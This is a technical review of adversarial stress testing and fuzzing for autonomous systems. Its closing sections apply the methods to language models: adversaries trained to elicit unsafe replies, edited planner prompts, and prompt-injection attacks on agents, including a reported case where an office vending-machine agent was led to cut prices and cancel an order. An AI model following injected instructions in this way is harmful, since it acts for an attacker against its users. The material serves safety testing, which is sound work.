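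Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote both versions of the fuzzer and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per method. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six tasks. The simpler version always found at least as many as the full one, and 175% more in a task based on a collision avoidance system for aircraft. In the seventh task, landing a spacecraft on the Moon, all three methods performed equally. The agent in that task failed from only about 0.5% of starting states, the lowest rate in the study. A map of 4 million starting states showed that the failures were clustered, but the fuzzers didn't manage to exploit this pattern.

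*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing, using an updated version of MDPFuzz. The agents' tasks were to drive an underpowered car up a hill, make a two-legged robot walk, and drive a car in CARLA. Each method had 12 hours per task and five repetitions. A crash counted only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same starting state, which excludes most impossible tests.

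| Method | Hill climbing | Walking robot | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

The table shows the average number of distinct crashes. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it. In CARLA, three fuzzers had higher averages than random testing. But the results for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz varied between repetitions by more than half of their averages, so QDFuzz's lead over random testing could easily be due to chance.

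The count also treats two crashes as distinct if they differ at all in their starting state or path. MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes in CARLA as random testing did, but when Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by the car's behavior, those from MDPFuzz fell into 2 groups on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing.

### When the system under test changes

Developers change a system many times before release, and an adversary trained against one version may be much weaker against the next, as in the ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues. If the adversary must be fully retrained for every new version, random simulation may take less computation.

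This objection applies mainly to adversaries that learn a reusable policy. A tree search has no separate training stage and runs again on each version, as random simulation must.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tried to reduce the amount of training needed by reusing adversaries trained on earlier versions of the system. In their driving test, a car with a blind spot had to yield to a pedestrian whose acceleration the adversary controlled. In one series, the blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions, as if engineers were gradually improving the car. In another, nine cars had blind spots in different directions. They set up two similar series in a simple grid world, where the adversary tried to catch another agent.

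The simplest approach was to keep the previous adversary's neural network and retrain only its last layer. The new adversary started out better than one trained from scratch, but ended up worse in three of the four series. Retraining the whole network might have worked better.

Another approach, called *attend, adapt and transfer*, trains a new network and combines its estimates with those of all the earlier ones:

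Q(s) = w₀(s) · Q_new(s) + w₁(s) · Q₁(s) + … + wₖ(s) · Qₖ(s)

Each Q is a list of estimated values for the possible disturbances in state s. The weights add up to 1, and the adversary learns them for each state. It can therefore rely on an old network in states where the system behaves as before, and on the new network in states where the system's behavior has changed.

For the car with the shrinking blind spot, this method in some cases needed less than a tenth of the training steps to match an adversary trained from scratch. In the grid world with an improving agent, it needed 50% fewer steps on some versions. When the grid-world agents behaved very differently, it took longer than training from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer solved this by letting the adversary also learn a transformation of the states and values. For example, a mirror image could turn a strategy for a blind spot on the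 left into one for the right. With this addition, the adversary needed up to 50% fewer steps than one trained from scratch.

If training from scratch takes 3 million steps per version, ten versions take 30 million. If transfer halves the steps needed for each version after the first, the total is 16.5 million, and if it cuts them tenfold, the total is 5.7 million. The tenfold reduction was among the best results, so 16.5 million is a safer estimate.

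These savings are relative to another learning adversary, and the study did not compare either one with random simulation. Corso and Kochenderfer also did not examine which kinds of failure each method finds, leaving that for later work. An adversary that relies on old networks might be slower to find a fault that the latest change introduced.

### When learning pays

The choice depends on how many runs the tester would need either way. If random runs fail with probability p, finding k failures takes k/p runs on average. An adversary that needs T training runs and then causes failures with probability q takes T + k/q. Learning therefore saves runs if

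T < k · (1/p − 1/q)

Rare failures make the right side large. Suppose training takes 10,000 runs, after which 5% of runs fail. If 1% of random runs fail, the adversary saves 80 runs per failure and has to find 125 failures to repay its training. If one random run in 100,000 fails, it has saved almost 90,000 runs by the time it finds its first. (Runs that fail during training would improve these figures.)

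However, T isn't fixed, because rare failures are also harder to learn from, especially if the score has no miss distance to guide the adversary toward the first failure. A misleading score can be worse than none. On the left turn, the deep learner reduced its distance to the car as intended, but it caused fewer crashes than random actions did. Records of earlier failures can also help, as they did with the failure predictors.

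Learning also helps more when each run is slow. In the walking task, QDFuzz made the robot fall in 5.6% of its tests, three times the rate of random testing. But it spent so long choosing tests that it ran fewer than a third as many as random testing and found fewer falls overall. A random test took about a tenth of a second in the walking task and about 18 seconds in the driving simulator CARLA, where QDFuzz completed only 8% fewer tests than random testing. A one-second delay between runs would make an adversary far too slow for the walking task but would hardly matter in a detailed driving simulator.

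Training an adversary is more worthwhile when it is used repeatedly, because the same training then helps find more failures. A developer who tests every new version can reuse much of the earlier training if the versions are similar. An outside assessor who tests one finished product has to justify all the training by the failures found in that single test.

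## What found failures and unsuccessful searches show

Whether or not a search finds failures, the conclusions a tester can draw depend on how the search chose its runs.

### When random simulation finds nothing

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this probability is about 5%. So if the failure rate were 0.1% or higher, a tester would see 3,000 runs without a failure at most 5% of the time. Statisticians say that the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This 95% limit is always close to 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, or almost a year at ten seconds a run.

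Strictly speaking, 95% confidence is not a 95% probability that this system's failure rate is below 0.1%. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian analysis, which starts from a belief about the failure rate before the test. If the tester starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability after 3,000 clean runs also happens to be about 95%.

Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance to at most 2e^(−2np²). This limit is too loose for rare failures. With the numbers above it is 1.99, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 5% would take about 1.8 million clean runs.

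The runs also have to test the same system. If engineers change the software after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

### When an adversary finds nothing

An adversary's 3,000 runs give no such limit, because it chooses disturbances based on earlier runs instead of drawing them at random from the disturbance model. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who comes from the right in 1% of random runs, and never hits one who comes from the left. The chance that 3,000 random runs all miss this fault is about one in 12 trillion. But an adversary might find a near miss on the left early on, use 2,950 runs to try variations of it, and choose only 50 at random. Those 50 have a 60% chance of missing the fault.

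An unsuccessful search still provides some evidence, but nobody can quantify it without knowing how good the adversary is. In the ship tests described earlier, a trained adversary caused far fewer collisions after a software change, but many more once it had trained on the new version. A tester can at least repeat the training and try a second learning algorithm. Random runs alongside the search also help, because the 3/n limit applies to those runs when they are counted separately.

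An adversary can also cause many failures in a system that rarely fails in random runs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial program that drives trucks. None of their 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, which puts the collision rate in the tested situation below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. A trained adversary then caused collisions in 94.6% of its runs. Both results can be true because the adversary's collisions can be so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the collision rate.

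### Coverage measures

Coverage measures are another way to decide when to stop testing. They describe how well the runs fill the space of possible disturbances or states, so they don't require a disturbance model.

One measure places a grid over the space and calculates how far each grid point is from the nearest test:

coverage = 1 − (average of min(d, δ)) / δ

Here d is the distance from a grid point to the nearest test, and δ is the grid spacing. Suppose a single disturbance can take values from 0 to 10, the grid points are the whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the tests used 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7.5. The coverage is 60%. With a grid ten times finer, the same six tests have a coverage of 6%. A coverage figure therefore means little without the grid spacing, and even full coverage can miss a failure that occurs only between two grid points.

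Another measure, *star discrepancy*, compares the share of tests in each region with the region's share of the space. If 90% of the tests fall in a region that makes up 10% of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.8 and the coverage is at most 20%. An adversary that concentrates on a dangerous region scores badly on this measure even when it works as intended.

Both measures become hard to use when there are many disturbances. The pedestrian crossing had six per time step, so a run of 50 steps has 300. Even dividing each range in half gives 2³⁰⁰ regions, about 10⁹⁰, and a million runs can reach at most a million of them.

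Measuring coverage of states instead of disturbances leaves fewer possibilities to cover, but many states may be impossible to reach. A car can't be on the far side of the crossing after half a second, for example, so coverage may never get close to 100%. Corso and colleagues describe a solution that tracks how much each new test increases coverage and stops testing when the increase becomes small. However, the increase can become small either because the tests have covered most of the reachable states or because the search is stuck, and this rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

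### How a wrong disturbance model changes the ranking

When a search finds failures, adaptive stress testing ranks them by likelihood, and that ranking depends on the disturbance model. Suppose two paths both end in a collision. Path A has a sensor error of 1.5 meters and a pedestrian who walks normally. Path B has no sensor error, but the pedestrian's acceleration is two standard deviations from the mean. The table shows how likely each path is compared with one that has no disturbances, assuming sensor error and pedestrian acceleration both follow bell curves.

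| Path | If sensor errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m | If the standard deviation is 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| A: sensor error | 0.011 | 0.325 |
| B: pedestrian accelerates | 0.135 | 0.135 |

If the tester assumes 0.5 meters, path B looks 12 times as likely as path A. But if the real figure is 1 meter, path A is 2.4 times as likely as path B, and engineers who trusted the tester's assumption would work on the wrong problem first. Both collisions are possible under either figure.

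Researchers often choose a disturbance model for convenience. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated an intersection and set the sensor noise at a level that would produce a reasonable number of failures. The resulting failure rates are useful for comparing search methods, but they don't estimate how often a real car would crash.

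Warner and colleagues avoided measuring real sensor noise by treating their noise model as an upper limit. The standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 meter plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, or 2 meters at 50 meters. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument accounts for the size of the errors but not their pattern over time. Their model, like the disturbance model in the ACAS X tests, scores each time step separately, so it assigns an extremely low probability to the steady error of a badly calibrated sensor. The collisions in this study required a steady error to the left.

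### From an adversary's failures to a failure probability

The share of an adversary's runs that fail shows how good the adversary is at causing failures. In one test in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024), a trained adversary made a simulated spacecraft miss its landing pad in 91% of runs, although the probability of failure under the disturbance model was about one in 1.8 million.

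Importance sampling corrects for the difference by weighting each failing run:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) Σ p(**x**) / q(**x**), summed over the failing runs

N is the total number of runs, p(**x**) is the likelihood of the disturbances under the disturbance model, and q(**x**) is their likelihood under the proposal distribution, which here is the adversary's. Suppose one disturbance, with a real probability of 0.001, always causes a failure and nothing else does. If the proposal draws it half the time, about 50 of 100 runs fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, which is the correct probability. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Random simulation would need about 100,000 runs for the same precision.

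The method works only if the proposal can produce every kind of failure. Suppose a second disturbance also always causes a failure and has a real probability of 0.004, which raises the true failure probability to 0.005. If the proposal never draws it, the estimate stays at about 0.001 however many runs the tester adds. If the proposal draws it on average once in 100,000 runs, the estimate is correct on average but almost useless. Out of 1,000 batches of 100 runs, about 999 will miss the second disturbance and give estimates of about 0.001. The remaining batch will include it once, with a weight of 400, and give an estimate of about 4, which is impossible for a probability.

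Large weights are therefore a warning sign. Corso and colleagues describe two precautions: adjusting the proposal to limit the largest weight, and combining the estimate with one from ordinary random simulation. Neither helps much if no run has yet produced the second kind of failure, because then there are no large weights to notice.

### Resampling learned failures

Adaptive stress testing doesn't directly provide a proposal, since its output is a set of failing paths or a policy. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, turn a policy into a proposal by adding randomness to it. At each step, they draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. In 95% of cases they add the disturbance that the policy recommends, and in the other 5% they leave the draw unchanged. If disturbances average zero, the proposal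 for each step is

q(x) = 0.05 p(x) + 0.95 p(x − π(s))

Lipkis and Agogino tested this on an aircraft that drifts in gusty wind as it approaches a runway and does nothing to correct its course. A run fails if the aircraft lands too far to the left or right. The example is simple enough that the failure probability can be calculated exactly. It is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, so random simulation would produce one failure in about 2.5 trillion runs on average. They trained the policy on 25,000 runs and then drew 10 million runs from the proposal. Their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low, with a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

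This is a good result for such a rare event, but the uncertainty is large enough that a range of three standard deviations around the estimate extends below zero. Longer runs increase the uncertainty because the weights for each step multiply. The unchanged 5% keeps the weight for any single step below 20, but over ten steps the product could in principle reach 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

Lipkis and Agogino also found that a policy that hasn't finished learning consistently underestimates the failure probability, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. They suggest using random simulation to set a separate upper limit, even if none of its runs fail. In the runway example, 10 million random runs without a failure would put the probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. That limit doesn't depend on the policy, but it is about 750,000 times the true value.

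In later work, Lipkis and Agogino avoided the unstable weights by using the policy as the starting point for *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that moves from one failing path to another and visits the more probable ones more often. They also trained a failure policy against ACAS sXu, the small-drone version of the collision avoidance system, and 97% of its runs ended in a near collision. Like the 91% for the spacecraft, this figure measures how well the adversary causes failures.

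### Counting different failures

An adversary tends to get stuck on one failure, which also inflates the number of failures it finds. According to Lipkis and Agogino, more training doesn't fix this in adaptive stress testing, because the best results will eventually all be small variations of the most likely failure.

Some searches even return failures that the tester already had. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined searches that start from failures recorded during an agent's training, as the tool Indago does. Such a search can return exact copies of the recorded failures, so they counted only new ones. The high failure counts for this kind of search in earlier studies may therefore overstate how many new failures it found.

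The records can also be out of date, because the agent keeps learning after a failure is recorded. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 recorded cases of the parking task with the finished agent. The outcome changed in 91 cases, 71 of them from failure to success, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. A tester should therefore rerun every failure with the finished agent before counting it.

After removing copies, a tester can group the remaining failures by what happened in them. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, described each collision as a sequence of events, such as a lane change followed by braking, and grouped collisions with similar sequences. They tested two highway driving programs and counted only collisions in which the adversary had left the tested car enough distance to react. For each program, about 200 different collisions fell into about 12 groups.

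Twelve groups are far easier for engineers to examine, but the number depends on how the tester describes events and how similar two sequences must be to share a group. Some algorithms require the tester to choose the number of groups in advance. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with every number from 2 to 40. Their method covered the most groups in almost every case, so its lead didn't depend on choosing a particular number.

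### Searching for variety

The search itself can also look for different failures, for example by making a failure less rewarding once the adversary has learned it. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) describes an algorithm that finds the step on the learned path where the chosen disturbance is most clearly better than the second-best one. It lowers the reward at that step and plans again, which gradually pushes the adversary toward other paths. The changed rewards no longer rank failures by likelihood, so the tester has to calculate the likelihoods separately.

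Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, instead searched for tests that had a high predicted chance of failure and also differed greatly from other tests. Their tool found up to 83% more unique failures in a driving task and up to 40% more in a parking task than Indago, which considers only the predicted chance of failure.

*Quality-diversity* algorithms divide all possible behavior into cells. One of them, MAP-Elites, stores the most dangerous test found so far in each cell and creates new tests by changing the stored ones. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) compared MAP-Elites with random testing and with novelty search, which looks for new behavior regardless of danger. Each method had 5,000 tests per task.

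| Task | Failures found by MAP-Elites, compared with random testing | Failures found by novelty search, compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 30% more | 56% more |
| Moon landing | up to 206% more | up to 152% more |
| Taxi on a grid | up to 12% more | 23% fewer |

The two algorithms found clearly more kinds of failing behavior only in the Moon landing task, where they found 189% and 138% more. Even that result depends on the measure of variety. Mazouni and colleagues defined behavior by the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. The failures varied widely by that definition, but the places where the runs ended were up to 30% less spread out than with random testing. The spacecraft probably touched down in many different ways and then crashed into the same edge of the landscape.

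Diffusion-based failure sampling, the method that Delecki and colleagues developed, tries to reproduce the whole range of failures in proportion to how likely they are. It uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network that gradually turns random noise into a realistic sample and is best known for generating images. Here each sample is a complete sequence of disturbances. Training works like this:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them, and record how close each run came to a failure.
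2. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences that lead to a requested distance from failure.
3. Request sequences closer to failure, simulate them, and add them to the data.
4. Retrain on the sequences that came closest, and repeat until enough of the new ones fail.

Delecki and colleagues compared this method with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, each with 100,000 simulations per training run. They tested the methods on the spacecraft landing and on a system that keeps an F-16 fighter jet from hitting the ground. To see what real failures looked like, they first collected 1,000 for each system by random simulation. The "matched" columns show the share of those failures that had a generated failure close by.

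| Method | Landing: runs that fail | Landing: real failures matched | F-16: runs that fail | F-16: real failures matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based sampling | 66.7% | 87.6% | 68.7% | 98.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91.2% | 3.1% | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | – | 42.4% | 34.1% |

In the landing test, adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate but matched almost none of the real failures. This partly follows from its goal. Its failure rate on the F-16 had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across five training runs, so some of the adversaries must have found almost no failures.

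This kind of comparison is possible only when random simulation can find enough failures. For the landing test, this took 2 billion runs, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Wang and colleagues later extended the method to varying starting positions at an intersection, and needed about 770 million random runs to collect 5,000 failures. If a system failed even less often, or the simulator were slower, a tester couldn't check which failures the diffusion model had missed.

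### From the simulator to the real system

These results apply to a simulated system. If 3,000 random runs in a simulator produce no failures, the 0.1% limit holds for that simulator and its disturbance model. A real car might have better brakes than the simulated car and avoid a collision that happened in the simulator. It might also crash for a reason the simulator leaves out.

Warner and colleagues addressed one part of this gap, most studies' use of simple driving programs, by testing commercial software from the trucking company Torc Robotics. This software was much harder to make fail. In random simulation, a standard research model of a driver collided in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial software never collided. The adversary added errors to the truck's measurements of another vehicle's position during a lane change. Both learning methods trained on 1,000 runs before the test.

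| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of the disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both methods therefore work on commercial software, but adaptive stress testing did not find the most likely failure. The difference in log-likelihood corresponds to a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹, although differences in run length may explain part of it. The adversary had settled on a poor solution, since a collision as likely as those from diffusion-based sampling would have scored better. It also pushed the measured position to the right before pushing it to the left, even though only the leftward error helped cause the collision. Diffusion-based sampling found collisions that were more plausible, but it found only nine, and in four of them the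 truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

To make the results useful to engineers, Warner and colleagues sorted 300 of the adversary's collisions into three groups and calculated a typical sequence of errors for each group. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every situation they tried. However, the truck, the road and the sensor errors were all simulated, and Warner and colleagues write that they did not explore how the results transfer to reality.

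Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, studied this transfer directly. Their method uses many tests of a cheap *proxy*, such as a simulator, to choose a small number of tests of the *target*, such as a real robot. A model trained on the target tests predicts how dangerous each new case is, and the proxy results correct the prediction:

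corrected risk = average of (r − βs) + average of βs

Here r is the predicted danger on the target and s is the measured danger on the proxy. The first average covers a small set of similar cases that have both values, and the second covers additional cases that have only proxy results. β depends on how closely r and s are related. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the proxy results have no effect.

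The correction helps very little when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the target. If their correlation is ρ, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². In a test of driving programs, the correlation was about 0.15 where failures occurred, so the variance fell by about 2% at most. Leaving the proxy out slightly raised the share of tests that revealed a failure, from 32% to 35%, though the failures were a little less varied. In a test of image recognition with real road scenes and computer-generated copies of them, the correlation was about 0.5, which allows a reduction of up to 25%. Using the proxy in that test raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 17% to 24%.

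Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as other methods. Only one of their four tasks involved a real machine, a four-legged robot that had to move at a commanded speed. After 10 random real tests, they used 2,000 simulated tests to help choose 20 more real ones. About 60% of the real tests ended in failure, compared with 50% for the best competing method, and about 20% were severe failures, compared with none. These differences are uncertain because there were only two repetitions of 30 tests.

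The simulation and the real robot also used different control programs, so the comparison combines the effect of moving to reality with the effect of changing the software. Many real failures happened when a fast command took the robot toward the cardboard boxes around the test area. Its obstacle avoidance then stopped it, which counted as a failure to keep the commanded speed. In a larger room, the same commands might not have caused failures.

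## Language models as the system under test

Adversarial stress testing also works on language models, with a conversation in place of a road or an airspace. The adversary is usually a second language model, and each disturbance is a message it writes. The system under test replies, and the adversary reads the dialogue before writing its next message. Nobody can write a formula for "harmful", so a classifier usually decides whether a reply is a failure. This classifier is often another language model, called a *judge*, that is given written instructions.

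In a plain chat, the transcript contains the whole state, so a search can return to any earlier point by resending the text up to that point. It doesn't have to replay the run, as the tests of ACAS X did. But most models generate text partly at random, so a message that causes a failure once may not cause it again.

The likelihood of a message is harder to define. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which comes from a language model's own predictions. The model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a probability based on the text before it. For a message of n tokens,

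log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier text)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the message has a probability of 0.001 and a perplexity of 10, as if the model had picked each token from ten equally likely ones. Natural text has a lower perplexity than gibberish. Perplexity averages log-likelihoods over tokens, whereas adaptive stress testing adds them up over the whole path, so perplexity doesn't penalize a message for being long.

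### Natural text that leads to toxic replies

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, used adaptive stress testing to find ordinary-sounding text that leads a model to write something unsafe. They tested *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. Each run began with a harmless comment from Reddit. The adversary continued the text, the model under test continued it further, and the two kept alternating for three turns. The reward for each of the adversary's messages was

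α · U(reply) + ζ · U(message and reply) − γ · log perplexity

U is the probability that a text is unsafe according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The second term covers exchanges in which the message and the reply are harmless separately but not together. The model under test calculates the perplexity, so a "likely" message is one that this model might have written. Adaptive stress testing usually ranks failures by likelihood alone. Here a more toxic reply can make up for a less likely message, and the weight γ sets how much more toxic it has to be.

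The adversary started as a copy of the model under test and learned from pairs of messages:

1. It wrote two alternative messages, and the model under test replied to each.
2. It did the same from both of the resulting conversations, and so on. Three turns give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs.
3. The reward determined the better message in each pair.
4. A method called identity preference optimization adjusted the adversary to favor the better messages.
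5. The updated adversary produced new pairs.

The table shows the results against Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source of the messages | Log perplexity | Replies rated unsafe | Exchanges rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Copy trained on prompts known to provoke toxic text | 3.53 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| AdvPrompter, which trains only on its successful messages | 4.42 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
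| Provocations written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Untrained copy | 3.07 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Hardy and colleagues summarize this as 5.1 times the success rate with messages that are 2.1 times as likely. The two figures seem to come from different comparisons. ASTPrompter succeeded about five times as often as the copy trained on toxic prompts, but that copy's messages were slightly more natural. The 2.1 figure matches the comparison with AdvPrompter.

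The figure of 2.1 is also per token, and such differences multiply over a message. ASTPrompter's log perplexity was 0.6 higher than the untrained copy's, which Hardy and colleagues call almost no change. That makes each token 1.8 times less likely on average, and a 20-token message about 160,000 times less likely.

Raising γ produced more natural messages and fewer unsafe replies. Yet when Hardy and colleagues sorted each method's messages by perplexity, the more natural ones succeeded more often. An adversary trained only for toxicity therefore drifts toward odd text, even though odd text doesn't seem to help it.

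They also tried each adversary on models it had not trained against, and the unsafety scores depended far more on the adversary than on the model under test. The adversary based on Mistral 7B averaged 0.66 to 0.76 against all four models, and the one based on TinyLlama averaged 0.06 to 0.07. Base models tend to continue in the style of the text they receive, so these scores may mostly reflect what the adversary wrote. The main results come from a single training run, and Llama Guard was used both to train the adversary and to grade it.

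### Changing what a driving model reads

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, used tree search on language models that plan actions, mainly on a simulated highway. The model reads a description of the traffic and chooses to change lanes, accelerate, slow down or carry on. The adversary does not move any cars. It freezes one moment and edits the text that the model reads, using nine possible changes:

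- instructing the model to drive conservatively or aggressively (two changes)
- removing the positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes of the vehicles (four changes)
- adding noise to the measurements
- shuffling the order of the details
- removing the worked examples

At least one type of measurement has to remain, so there are 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 versions of each prompt. The search samples five decisions from the model for each version it tries, then scores them. Two of the three scoring measures describe how much the decisions differ, and the third describes how badly they turn out in the simulator. The adversary's reward for a change is the resulting increase in the score. The reward has no likelihood term, so the adversary is not penalized for hiding three of the four measurements, however rarely those sensors fail together.

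Chakraborty and colleagues searched 20 moments for each of three small models. Llama 3.2 3B made at least three different decisions out of five in about 60% of the versions tried, compared with about 50% for Dolphin 3.0 8B and between 18% and 27% for Qwen 3 8B. Disagreement isn't a failure in itself, since a driver who can't see any speeds has good reason to hesitate.

The full search covered practically all 240 versions, and shorter searches covered 60. With the measures of disagreement, about 45% of the versions visited were uncertain in both cases. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the shorter searches are efficient, but 60 versions chosen at random would also average about 45%. A search that had learned where the model was unreliable should have found a higher share, so these numbers show no advantage over random sampling.

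The stored results can also serve as a failure predictor. For a new moment on the highway, the predictor finds the most similar stored moment and uses it to estimate whether the model will be uncertain. Depending on the model and the search, it ranked a moment when the model was uncertain above one when it was not between 45% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Adversaries that attack agents

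An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, for example to read email or run code. Many tests of agents involve *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent will read so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an adversary gains from remembering its earlier attempts. They set three commercial models against each other on 21 tasks, with up to 15 attempts per search. The model under test started afresh each time, while the adversary kept its old messages, the replies and the scorer's feedback. The adversary's weights never changed, so it learned only from the text in its context.

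Depending on the model under test, 0% to 1% of searches succeeded on the first attempt and 7.9% to 16.8% succeeded within 15 attempts. Part of this increase comes from trying more often. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded at the first-attempt rate of about 3 in 945, roughly 5% of searches would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with the 11.4% observed. A separate test on three of the tasks isolated the effect of memory. With the same limit of 15 attempts, an adversary that remembered its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 searches, while an adversary without that memory succeeded in none.

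Jain and colleagues also re-sent the messages from 62 successful searches. The messages worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different one. A failing path is less reproducible than in a simulator with fixed seeds, and provides little evidence about other models.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. For prompt injection, it can change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It sees the user's latest message and the original content, and it can try drafts on the model under test a limited number of times. Only the final draft can earn a reward. Attacks that fail automatic rule checks, for example by using the wrong format for a tool result, earn nothing.

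The models under test also learn during this training, whereas in adaptive stress testing the system under test stays fixed. OpenAI uses the adversary to improve its models as well as to test them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the adversary and the model together. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the adversary, it did well mainly against the model it had trained against, like the adversary in the ship tests.

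They also compared an adversary that read the results of its earlier drafts with one that made independent attempts. The one that read its results, which had no special training, succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and the gap grew with more queries. On scenarios from a public competition, the trained adversary beat both the human competitors and GPT-5.5, even when GPT-5.5 could also try out drafts. On ten data theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with the trained adversary on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. These comparisons don't count the computation used to train the adversary, which was about as much as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models.

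One attack also worked outside the simulation. The adversary practiced on a simulated copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order a new item and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks from GPT-Red. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks then succeeded on the competition scenarios. Other tests are more informative, because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red. After a manual check removed a grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack written by human competitors. It resisted between just over half and 89% of difficult attacks from sets held out of its training.

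*CART* (2026) compared adaptive search with replaying a fixed list of prompts. In tests on agents, the replay found almost no failures, while the adaptive search found a substantial number of failures in every model. A fixed list is a weak baseline because it can't benefit from additional runs.

### Difficult users

An agent can fail without anyone attacking it. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, built StressSim, an adversary that plays a customer who is hard to deal with but honestly wants the task done. After each batch of conversations, a language model reads what happened and rewrites the customer's tactics, and the search keeps the most effective versions. It uses 20 runs per task. The score of a run is

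−(share of subtasks completed) − 5 if the conversation is invalid

A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one always scores worse, even if the agent fails completely. For a conversation to be valid, the customer has to give all the necessary information, stay consistent and plausible, and keep pursuing the goal. Language models judge validity as well.

The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash completed its tasks in valid conversations. The hand-written customer comes from earlier work and asks for services that the agent can't provide.

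| Tasks | Ordinary simulated customer | Hand-written difficult customer | StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ (general bookings and inquiries) | 94.0% | 65.2% | 85.6% |
| Retail | 58.8% | 54.4% | 38.4% |
| Airline | 38.0% | 37.2% | 28.8% |

StressSim was harder for the agents than the hand-written customer in retail and airline tasks, but the hand-written customer was much harder on MultiWOZ. Sharma and colleagues attribute the MultiWOZ result to the hand-written customer straying from its goal. That explanation fits the other two agents they tested but not Gemini, for which 98% of the hand-written customer's first conversations were valid. So the search missed a simple tactic that a person had already thought of.

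### Stresses without a learning adversary

*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a similar name that doesn't learn. A language model rewrites a harmless question about a moral problem to include two of five fixed types of stress: time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflict of interest. In each later round, the method adds another randomly drawn stress to the tested model's previous reply and uses the result as the next prompt.

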